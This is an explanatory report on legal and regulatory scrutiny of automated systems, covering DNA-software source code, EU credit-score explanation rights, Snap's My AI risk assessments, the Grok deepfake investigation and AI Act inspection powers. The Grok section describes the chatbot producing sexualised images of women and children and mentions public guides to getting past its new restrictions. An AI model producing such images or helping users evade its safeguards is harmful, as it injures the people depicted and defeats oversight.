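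The New York decision may leave room for inspection in later cases. A concurring opinion suggested that trial judges could grant access under a protective order, and the New York Appellate Digest (2022) treats this as an open question. Wakefield had also argued that he had a constitutional right to confront the software as a witness against him. A lower appeals court ruled in 2019 that cross-examining Perlin was enough. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Wakefield's lawyer, Hug (2022), then asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the right to confront witnesses requires disclosure of source code.

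### Proposed Rule 707

Neither state's ruling binds the federal courts, where a committee has spent three years considering new evidence rules for AI. Under the existing Rule 702, an expert who relies on software must show that its methods are reliable. Rule 702 does not clearly apply if a technician with no knowledge of how a program works presents its output. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability standards to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. It would not have covered Pickett's case, because Perlin testified as an expert.

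The committee invited public comment from August 2025 to February 2026 and received 59 written responses. Minutes attached to Judge Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) record three comments in full support, 27 in support with changes and 27 against. Critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, or feared that the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert. The Department of Justice preferred no rule, arguing that the problem had yet to appear in court. A federal defender disagreed and told the committee that colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents might need no expert, but wanted more scrutiny if an AI tool then inferred relationships from the data.

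In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to seek another round of comment. The new version refers to artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, and the draft explanatory note gives convincing validation tests as an example. A dispute like the one over TrueAllele's studies could therefore arise again in federal court.

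Under the note, judges would also consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. This would give the party offering the evidence a reason to allow inspection, but it would not give the other side a right to the code.

According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee's parent body declined to act on the proposed rule in June and sent it back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needed the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports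 that officials are moving slowly towards shelving the project.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has proposed using the hearsay rule instead. The rule generally stops witnesses from testifying about what another person told them, and Bellin would extend it to testimony about an AI system's output. The committee had considered hearsay a poor fit, because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine a program. In the abstract posted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), Bellin answers that hearsay law already has a well-developed way of sorting statements that courts should admit from those they should exclude. His proposal leaves expert witnesses to the existing rules, so it would not decide a request like Pickett's either.

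## A refused phone contract and the secret credit score

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost about €10 a month. It relied on a credit score that Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit bureau, had calculated automatically. The customer, called CK in the court papers, asked how the bureau had reached the score, and it replied that its algorithm was a trade secret. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the bureau owed her an explanation she could understand. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a secret, it has to show the secret to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

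### A good score and a refusal

CK first complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain its reasoning. The bureau challenged the order. In October 2019 a federal court found that the bureau had neither given CK meaningful information nor properly justified withholding it. The bureau had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not show what had counted against her.

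The bureau told CK little, but it did say that she had very good credit, which contradicted the operator's claim that she could not afford €10 a month. CK could not tell whether the bureau's account was false, the bureau had sent the operator a different score, or the operator had misread the score. The judge who later handled the case in Vienna thought it highly likely that the bureau's account was false.

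The 2019 judgment was final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the bureau had already done enough, although it had supplied nothing new. CK took the city to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court. Before the judge could enforce the judgment, someone had to specify what the bureau owed her, and the court appointed a university professor to do it. The expert's minimum list had four items:

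1. the personal data that went into the score;
2. the mathematical formula;
3. the value the bureau had given CK on each factor;
4. the ranges within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted a way to check that this formula was the real one. The bureau would have to produce at least 100 other people's scores, calculated under the same rules in the months before and after CK's, and document them fully. It could ask the court to pick a smaller sample of at least 25. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the bureau's computer systems. The old scores would serve as an audit record, since a formula that reproduces 100 of them is unlikely to be one the bureau made up for the court.

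### What counts as an explanation

CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions. It covers decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. People can often contest such a decision and ask for human intervention.

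In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court had ruled that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains. That ruling largely prevents a bureau from arguing that it only supplies a number and that the phone company makes the decision.

In CK's case, the Court reasoned that the right exists to let people contest decisions effectively, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons. A company therefore has to explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, even if its system is complex. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step is enough, because few people could use either. The Court suggested that for a credit score, it might be enough to tell the person how much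 a change in their data would have changed the result.

Unlike the expert, who had asked what CK would need to recalculate her score, the Court asked what she would need to contest it. The Court did not adopt the list of 100 comparison scores, but it did address the contradiction in her case. If the bureau had sent the operator a different profile from the one it showed CK, she was entitled to see that profile and an explanation of the difference.

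### Who decides what stays secret

The Court's procedure for trade secrets has four steps:

1. The company identifies the parts of the required information that it believes contain trade secrets or other people's personal data.
2. It gives that material to the data protection authority or the court. Nobody has to establish beforehand that it really is secret.
3. The authority or court weighs the person's interest in understanding and contesting the decision against the interests of the company or the other people.
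4. It decides how much the person may see. Some material can stay secret, but a company cannot use secrecy to refuse all information.

This inspection is confidential, and the GDPR binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy even after they leave. The competing interests have to be weighed case by case. The Court held that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally ruling out access whenever it would endanger a business secret. Germany had a similar tradition. Blasek (2025) recalls a 2014 decision in which the country's highest civil court protected score formulas, weights and comparison groups as trade secrets, ahead of the interest in transparency. Such a blanket preference seems unlikely to survive the 2025 ruling.

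CK gained less than the defendant in New Jersey whose expert was to inspect the DNA software's source code. The Vienna court had asked what rights she must keep if only the authority sees the secret, but the Court of Justice gave no separate answer. In a lawsuit over stolen trade secrets, each party is guaranteed that someone on its side will see the material. The judgment gives people in CK's position no such guarantee, so they may have to trust the authority's reading of it.

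Arthur Cox advises companies to prepare a simple explanation in the hope of not having to hand over their algorithms. This gives companies a good reason to write clearly, but a fluent, inaccurate explanation may also satisfy the customer, and then nobody checks it against the system.

### An example of an adequate explanation

Austria's data protection authority set out what an explanation must contain in a September 2025 decision against KSV1870, another credit bureau (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The bureau had to disclose the data and statistical principles behind the score and explain how each input affected it. It also had to describe, in language an average person understands, how the score could affect a person's contract.

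Suppose a bureau scores people from 0 to 100, and a phone company automatically refuses anyone below 60. Maria, an invented customer, scores 52. The bureau tells her that it adds up points for four pieces of information, based on how often people with similar records failed to pay their bills. It then shows her what her score would have been if one of them had been different:

| Information | Maria's record | Alternative | Score with that one change |
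|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills | One, now with a debt collector | None | 67 |
| Time at current address | Eight months | Three years | 58 |
| Credit applications in the past year | Two | None | 54 |
| Age | 34 | 44 | 53 |

The unpaid bill took 15 points off Maria's score, and she would have got the contract without it. If the bill belongs to someone with the same name, she knows what to dispute. She can also see that her recent move would not have mattered on its own. This is a simple points system, so she can add the effects and see that three years at her address and no recent applications would have brought her to exactly 60. In a model whose inputs affect one another, that sum could be wrong, and the bureau would have to calculate the combination separately.

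The table leaves most of the system secret. Maria does not see any source code or learn how many points she would lose for two unpaid bills, where the age bands begin and end, or how the bureau derived the points from past customers. But the letter reveals a few differences between values, and a competitor who collected hundreds of such letters could reconstruct much of a simple scoring table. If the bureau thought this risk too great, it could give the exact figures to the authority and propose a less precise version for Maria.

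### How regulators and courts have applied the ruling

Within two weeks of the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) wrote to the trade association for Austrian credit bureaus. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, because an explanation must address the individual case. Bureaus that claimed secrecy would have to submit the material, and those that failed to explain or cooperate could face fines.

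One bureau soon lost a case over this. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a federal ruling from May 2025 on a complaint from December 2018. The bureau's claim of trade secrecy failed because it never specified or submitted the information it considered secret, despite repeated requests from the court. It had earlier said that it held no specific scores for the complainant, but it emerged during the proceedings that it had sent companies scores indicating "very good creditworthiness" in 2016 and 2018. It was probably the same bureau as in CK's case, since both had gone through a merger on the same day.

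The customer in the KSV1870 case applied for an energy contract in October 2023. Within a minute, the supplier sent a welcome email and then a refusal based on KSV1870's score. The Datenschutzbehörde concluded that nobody could have checked the application in that time. By the time the supplier offered other terms, the customer had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere. KSV1870 said it had explained its logic precisely while protecting its secrets. The authority disagreed and gave KSV1870 four weeks to provide a full explanation. It also banned the bureau from calculating scores for such automated decisions without consent, but the ban covered only this customer.

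German authorities have acted too. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025 for sending standard text to people whose credit card applications it had rejected automatically, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. In November a court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA had not adequately explained a score of 85.96% to a consumer whose loan application had failed. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court wanted the specific factors and their weights. SCHUFA reformed its score in 2026, which PwC Legal describes as a response to concerns about transparency and data protection that grew after the EU rulings. This is the clearest sign so far that a scoring system itself has changed, though other pressures may have contributed.

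Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since narrowed the right. Its June 2026 decision concerned a consumer whose score a mail-order retailer had looked up in 2019. A lower court had found that the retailer could automatically refuse payment by instalments, but not that it had done so to this consumer. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that the possibility alone was not enough. A person must therefore establish what the retailer did with the score, and the retailer usually holds the records that would show this. German trial courts have been more generous. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes one in Bamberg that inferred the score's decisive role partly from the fact that SCHUFA sells it.

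On the same day, the Austrian court decided that general economic statistics are not personal data, even when they are used to calculate one person's credit score, so consumers cannot demand them under the ordinary right to see their own data. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* notes that the court left open whether a bureau might still have to disclose them as part of explaining its scoring logic.

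### What one person's explanation cannot reveal

Even an accurate explanation may describe a bad rule. Suppose a bureau confuses the residents of a new apartment block with earlier tenants who left debts. Each resident could receive a truthful letter saying that the address lowered their score, and might think nothing was wrong. To find out whether scores are too low for the whole group, an investigator would need to compare many residents' scores with records of who later paid their bills. The 100 scores that the Vienna expert requested could show whether the bureau applied its formula consistently, but not whether the formula accurately predicts who will pay.

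A data protection authority could ask for such records, because the GDPR gives it access to all the information it needs for its work. But a single complaint gives the authority little reason to investigate so broadly, and the remedy can also be narrow, as the ban in the KSV1870 case was.

Authorities also need time and technical skill. The Vienna judge needed a professor to determine what the bureau should hand over, even though the professor thought a simple formula could express the score. In the case that began in December 2018, the data protection authority missed its six-month deadline, and the complainant waited more than six years for a ruling. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts that the new task will add to authorities' burden. The law firm CMS, in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), points out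 that nobody has settled how much information companies must submit or how authorities will keep it secure. It also fears that countries will apply the ruling differently.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would let a company refuse a request for access, or charge for it, if the person was abusing their rights for purposes other than data protection, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. A credit bureau might argue that a request like CK's is abusive because she mainly wants a phone contract. Its case would be weak, because the Court ties the right to an explanation to the person's right under the GDPR to contest the decision.

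Member states were discussing a compromise text in February 2026. By June, negotiators had provisionally agreed on the package's separate AI law, and the two parts had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Austria's Datenschutzbehörde had predicted at least two to three years of negotiations over the GDPR changes in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025).

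## Risk assessments for the chatbots on Snapchat and X

The privacy law that CK relied on also requires companies to assess risky uses of personal data before starting them. The UK kept its own version of that law after leaving the EU. In 2023 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), demanded Snap's assessment of My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. The ICO closed the case without a penalty after Snap rewrote the document. In January 2026 the European Commission began investigating Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before it deployed Grok's features.

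### My AI and its young users

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It released My AI to subscribers of its paid service, Snapchat+, on 27 February and to all UK users on 19 April. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK in May, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

My AI runs on a language model from OpenAI. When someone asks a question, Snap passes it on with the person's earlier questions, their city if they share their location, whether they are under 18, and Snap's own instructions on how to answer. Snap checks the reply against a list of terms before showing it. If the question suggests the person wants to buy something, Snap also sends it to Microsoft, which supplies an advertisement.

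Many of My AI's first users were children. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) reports that 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 35.5% of its daily users between 1 March and 18 April 2023. In a later count, that age group made up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily users in the UK.

UK law requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The company has to describe how it will use the data, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and list its safeguards. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the company must consult the ICO before it begins.

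### Five versions of one assessment

In March 2023, Snap asked the ICO for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda. They met on 20 April, the day after My AI's full release. When the ICO asked informally for the risk assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. It offered to answer some general questions instead. On 19 May, the ICO formally demanded every version of the assessment.

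| Version | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 February 2023 | Three days before the launch for subscribers |
| Second | 13 April 2023 | Six days before the release to all UK users |
| Third | 19 May 2023 | The day of the ICO's formal demand |
| Fourth | 26 May 2023 | The day Snap gave it to the ICO |
| Fifth | 22 November 2023 | Nearly seven weeks after the ICO's preliminary notice |

Snap handed over the three oldest versions on 31 May with passages redacted. It said it had removed confidential links to internal documents because they were not material to the inquiry and disclosing them widely could endanger its data security. The ICO disagreed, since the linked documents contained Snap's detailed privacy and risk assessments. It insisted on unredacted copies and, because it had the legal power to read the files itself, received them on 5 June. The ICO later removed user numbers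 and parts of Snap's instructions to the model from its published decision, but left in the percentages of teenage users.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice. It had provisionally concluded that the first four versions of Snap's risk assessment failed every part of the legal test, and it proposed to order Snap to stop using UK users' data for My AI until the ICO confirmed that a new assessment complied.

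The early versions rated each risk in a table, mostly in single words and without giving reasons. Snap had written that the risks would be "compounded" for teenagers, yet the two versions written before the launches listed no extra safeguards for them. Snap also claimed that its policies virtually eliminated the risk of anyone tracking users' conversations, without explaining what the policies were. It did not clearly describe the sensitive information that people might reveal to a chatbot. The ICO could compare this part of the assessment with an audit record, Snap's daily log of problems with My AI's answers, which it cited as evidence that Snap was processing data about users' ethnicity and sexual orientation.

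### A "high" risk that Snap called a mistake

All four early versions rated the risk to teenagers as high both before and after safeguards, and marked the remaining risk "accepted". Taken literally, these ratings meant that Snap should have consulted the ICO before the launch, but it had not.

Snap replied that the rating was an error that someone had made in the first version and the team had repeated in the next three without noticing. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that meetings from 22 to 24 February had found the remaining risk to be medium. The ICO accepted the explanation, although it pointed out some inconsistencies in Snap's account and remarked that the mistake had gone unnoticed through four rounds of a process that Snap described as "careful, thorough and rigorous".

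The ICO therefore gave more weight to a statement written months later than to four dated documents. The statement may well have been true, but the ICO cites no minutes of the February meetings. Minutes would have been much better evidence of what Snap decided at the time. The records of human decisions that Ojewale and colleagues propose would provide this kind of evidence.

### What changed in the product and what changed on paper

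In the fifth version, Snap traced a message through its own systems, OpenAI's and Microsoft's, and stated how long it kept each kind of data. It rated the likelihood and severity of seven risks. It also explained how far its safeguards reduced them and why it had rejected other safeguards. It assessed the risks to teenagers separately. For example, it rated the risk of My AI showing them unsuitable content as high before safeguards and medium afterwards.

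| Change | Product or paper | When |
|---|---|---|
| New notice for people using My AI for the first time | Product | 18 December 2023 on iPhones, 22 December on Android |
| Parents can switch My AI off for their child | Product | Snap told the ICO in February 2024 |
| Full account of data flows, storage periods and security | Paper | 22 November 2023 |
| Remaining risk to teenagers corrected from high to medium | Paper | 22 November 2023 |
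| Telling OpenAI's model that a user is under 18 | Paper: Snap already did this, but now listed it as a safeguard for children | In use by July 2023 |

In its first three assessments, Snap relied on the notice to warn users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Between May and December 2023, that warning appeared only on a support page, and Snap did not explain why it had moved it. The new notice reached users about four weeks after Snap submitted the fifth assessment. The law allows this delay because an assessment covers planned safeguards as well as existing ones.

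In May 2024 the ICO decided that the fifth version had met the legal requirements as of 22 November 2023. Snap had now written the compliant assessment that the ICO's proposed order would have required, so the order was no longer needed. The ICO made no final finding on whether the February version had been adequate. By the time Snap submitted the fifth version, people had been using My AI for almost nine months.

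The ICO checked whether Snap had considered the right questions but mostly did not assess its answers. Snap had concluded, for instance, that people would probably be more tentative with My AI than with a search engine. The ICO expressly declined to judge whether that was reasonable, although it had evidence of users revealing sensitive information. In its closing statement, the ICO (2024) called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" and said it would keep monitoring the chatbot.

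### What EU law requires of large platforms

X faces a broader set of duties. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, has special rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission put X in this group in April 2023. Four articles matter here:

- **Article 34.** The platform assesses the risks that its service and related systems pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. It does this every year, and also before it deploys a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
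- **Article 35.** It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found.
- **Article 37.** It pays for an independent audit at least once a year and gives the auditors access to relevant data and premises.
- **Article 42.** It sends the assessment and audit reports to the Commission, and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission gets the full text and the reasons for each removal.

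None of these articles requires the Commission to approve a feature before release. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The delay before publication has already caused a dispute over secrecy. The Commission refused a journalist's request for X's 2023 risk assessment without analysing the document. It presumed that disclosure could undermine X's commercial interests, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission should analyse risk assessment report of social media firm X* (2025). The Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found this to be maladministration. X published the report in November 2024, as Article 42 required, while she was still investigating the complaint. The Court of Justice had already rejected a similar blanket rule in CK's case.

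### The images and the Commission's investigation

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photos of real people. They had it undress women and children and put them in sexualised poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes how the victims also included celebrities and politicians, and how any ordinary photo posted online could be used.

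In X's first public response, early in January, its safety team warned users that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the warning in a report on a separate investigation by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

The Commission opened its own case on 26 January. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is mainly investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental health. It is also investigating whether X wrote a special risk assessment of Grok's features and sent it to the Commission before deploying them. The Commission wrote that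 the risks "seem to have materialised". It also widened an investigation from December 2023 into the system that chooses which posts people see.

Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, announced technical restrictions on image generation in January, but they did not end the problem. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com in June, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly. The images are limited evidence about X, because Grok.com is a separate website and images still online in June could be older than the restrictions. The guides are more worrying, because they suggest that determined users could still get past the new safeguards.

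The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle published her article. That week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect under the AI Act, which also gives the Commission separate powers over AI models. X is contesting an earlier DSA fine of €120 million, known mainly for penalising the platform's blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's court challenge. The Commission took two years to impose that fine, and it may expect similar resistance over Grok.

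### What X had written about the risk

X's August 2025 assessment covers the year to the end of June 2025. X (2025) wrote that all products go through safety checks before deployment and that it follows a process for identifying features with a critical impact, as Article 34 requires. But according to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk, even though it was already part of the platform.

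X did discuss generative AI in general terms. It noted that new models made it easier to create illegal content, which people might then spread on X, and said that it enforced its rules whether a person or an AI had made a post. This covers harmful images made elsewhere and posted on X, but not the possibility that a tool on X might make them.

The report gives child sexual abuse material its lowest priority. X reached this rating in stages:

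1. It judged such material likely to almost certain to appear on the platform.
2. It judged the harm severe and impossible to undo, but its reach only moderate, because users reported it less often than other violations.
3. Together, these made the risk high before safeguards.
4. It judged its safeguards to be well defined and regularly managed, which brought the remaining risk down to low.

X based likelihood on how many accounts and posts it had acted against, and reach on how many reports it had received. These are sensible measures for a problem that already exists. A new feature has no such history, so the same method would show little risk at launch. Assessing the feature before then requires testing what it can do.

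Some of the safeguards also work better on old images than on new ones. X compares uploads with databases of known abuse material, and an image that Grok has just made will not be in any of them. X lists another scanning tool that may recognise new material, but it removed most of the tool's description from the public version. It also removed the number of suspended accounts and the share of user reports, so the public can see the "low" rating but not most of the figures behind it.

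Vergnolle criticises the reports for treating the protection of minors mostly as a question of age checks and children's access to X. A child whose photo someone else uploads may not have an account, so age checks may not protect them.

An outside auditor reviews X's compliance every year. BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) is 86 pages long and includes appendices on test procedures and sampling. But an annual audit may come months after a company releases a risky feature, so Article 34 requires a separate assessment before deployment.

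### What a missing or late assessment proves

If X released a high-risk feature without assessing it, that alone breaches the DSA, but the Commission would first have to establish that the duty to assess applied. X could argue that Grok is a separate service, or that nobody could have expected the feature to have a critical impact. Vergnolle studied how the two companies and their products fit together, and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, both of which Article 34 covers. She argues that if platforms could exclude a chatbot built into their own pages from their assessments, they could decide for themselves which risks to report.

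X may have assessed Grok even though Grok does not appear in the published reports. The latest report covers the period up to June 2025, and X could have sent the Commission an as yet unpublished special report on a later feature. The Commission knows whether it received one, but outsiders will probably have to wait for its findings.

The images Grok produced prove that it is dangerous. A missing risk assessment doesn't prove that about a product, but the assessment would help to show what X's managers knew, which safeguards they considered and why they went ahead.

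Snap's fifth assessment has a related weakness, because Snap wrote it after reading the ICO's objections. It is good evidence of how My AI worked in November 2023, but it reveals little about what Snap had considered in February. The short, careless early versions are better evidence of that.

The early versions of Snap's risk assessment also hurt the company, because the ICO could cite their "high" rating against it. Companies might conclude that it is safer to write nothing. The DSA discourages this by making the assessment compulsory and setting the same maximum fine for failing to do one as for failing to reduce the risk.

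Producing a risk assessment every year is not enough either. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), also from 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta misjudged how likely and how severe the harm was, overlooked tactics that scammers used repeatedly, and did too little to stop them. These findings go further than the ICO's review of Snap, which left most of Snap's conclusions untouched. The Commission's process is also slow. It opened the case in April 2024, and Meta can still reply before any final decision.

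### Would an earlier review have caught the misuse?

The misuse of Grok was easy to foresee. X had warned in its 2025 assessment that AI tools and deepfakes could increase the risk of child sexual abuse material. The company had also just connected its systems to StopNCII.org, a service that helps stop people sharing intimate images without consent. A reviewer could have tested for this misuse in minutes, without access to source code or model weights, by uploading a photo of a consenting adult and asking Grok to remove some of the clothing.

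Vergnolle believes Grok's makers chose to leave out safeguards because they put speed, edginess and market value first. She cites reports that its safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If she is right, a review that found the problem might not have stopped the release by itself, since the Commission had no veto over the launch. But it would have left a dated warning on file, making it much harder for the company to blame only its users.

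Earlier review of My AI might have achieved more. If Snap had accepted its own "high" rating and consulted the ICO on 24 February 2023, the ICO would normally have had up to eight weeks, until 21 April, to give written advice. That was two days after the actual release to all users. With a short delay to the release, the ICO could have asked for safeguards for teenagers before most of them had access to the chatbot. But it would also have been relying on the warning about sensitive information, which Snap moved to a support page in May. The ICO would have had to review the chatbot again after the launch to notice that change.

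## The EU AI Act's steps from documents to source code

A reviewer could have tested Grok for misuse by uploading one photo. Discrimination by a hiring tool is harder to find, because it may show only across thousands of applications, and its cause may lie in the training data or the code. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets national authorities inspect such a system in steps. Authorities start with the maker's documents and logs, then examine its datasets, and may demand source code only if testing and auditing prove insufficient. For general-purpose models, which the European Commission supervises directly, fewer steps are needed to reach the source code.

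### Which rules apply now

The full sequence of steps applies to "high-risk" systems. These are either parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring, education, credit or law enforcement. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for both groups. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers justified the delay by saying that late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

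| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that make general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems embedded in products |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start on two dates, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) places hiring software in the earlier group, whose rules start in December 2027. Until then, an authority that suspects a problem with a hiring tool has to rely mainly on discrimination and privacy law. Some tools may remain exempt for longer, because the original Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their makers later change the design significantly.

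### What the maker has to record

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then adopt safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

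Under Article 11, the provider writes all this up in technical documentation before it sells the system. The file covers the design choices, the origin of the data, the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, and the test reports, which must be dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider of a hiring tool certifies its own compliance, and no outsider has to read the file before release, so an authority may not read it until something has gone wrong.

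Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that others can trace how it worked and spot risky situations. The Act lists minimum contents for these logs only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Providers of hiring tools therefore have to decide for themselves which events to log, and a poor choice could leave an investigator without the score that a rejected applicant received.

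Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but Article 19 sets a minimum of only six months for logs. If an applicant complains after seven months, the authority can still read what the provider expected of the system, but the log of that applicant's case may have been deleted.

Article 21 requires the provider to give authorities, on a reasoned request, the documents that show the system complies and any logs under the provider's control. The employer may hold other logs and, like the provider, must normally keep them for at least six months.

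### When an authority may demand source code

Each country appoints market surveillance authorities, which check whether products obey EU law. The European Commission's *Article 74*, an official online text of the amended law, gives them full access, remotely where appropriate, to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as their task requires. General product law also lets them inspect without notice and obtain samples under a false identity, so an authority could test a hiring tool without revealing who it was to the provider.

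To see the source code, the authority must send the provider a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. Testing, auditing and checks based on the provider's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

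Both conditions must hold. A trade-secret claim does not defeat a request that meets them, but the provider can dispute whether the request meets them. Because the second condition uses "or", the authority does not have to run every conceivable test if the ones it ran could not answer its question. But the Act does not specify how much testing is enough, so a provider that wants to delay can keep suggesting more tests.

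This sequence works well for faults that testing can reveal, as testing did with some errors in the DNA program STRmix. It would have worked badly for New York's FST, whose validation materials contained no sign of the function that dropped data from the calculation. An authority with favourable test results would struggle to argue that the tests had proved insufficient. The New Jersey court required less when it ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code to the defence despite 36 validation studies.

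The Act's paragraph on source code does not mention model weights. The weights of a tool trained on past hiring decisions largely determine who gets a high score, and the code may show little about them. An authority can still study the model's behaviour by running it, but a provider might argue that the right to read code does not entitle the authority to a copy of the weights.

### An investigation of a hiring tool

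Suppose a company starts selling a tool in January 2028 that scores CVs from 0 to 100 and passes those above 70 to a recruiter. A woman who has returned from a year of parental leave applies for a job and is unsuccessful. Four months later she complains to the authority, as Article 85 allows according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The authority might proceed like this (all the figures are invented):

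| Step | What the authority finds | Why it goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and documentation | The provider names sex discrimination as a risk but tested only overall accuracy. It lists skills, qualifications and years of experience as the inputs. | The file contains no evidence on the risk that the provider itself identified. |
| Logs | The tool passed 1,200 of 4,000 men (30%) and 540 of 3,000 women (18%). | The gap is large, but the men may have had better qualifications for these jobs. |
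| Datasets | Four-fifths of the past hires in the training data were men, and very few had taken a career break. | The tool could have learned a bias from this data, but the data cannot prove that it did. |
| Tests with 500 pairs of CVs, identical except that one has a year of parental leave | In 90 pairs only the CV without the break passed. In 5 pairs only the other one did. | None of the documented inputs explains the difference. |
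| Source code | Before scoring, an undocumented step turns employment dates into a measure of "continuity". | The authority can now order a specific correction and repeat the 500 tests. |

The same investigation could have ended earlier. If the provider had tested men and women separately and its results matched the logs, the authority might have had no reason to ask for the training data. If the gap had disappeared when the authority compared applicants with similar qualifications, the authority would have had a weak case for asking for the source code.

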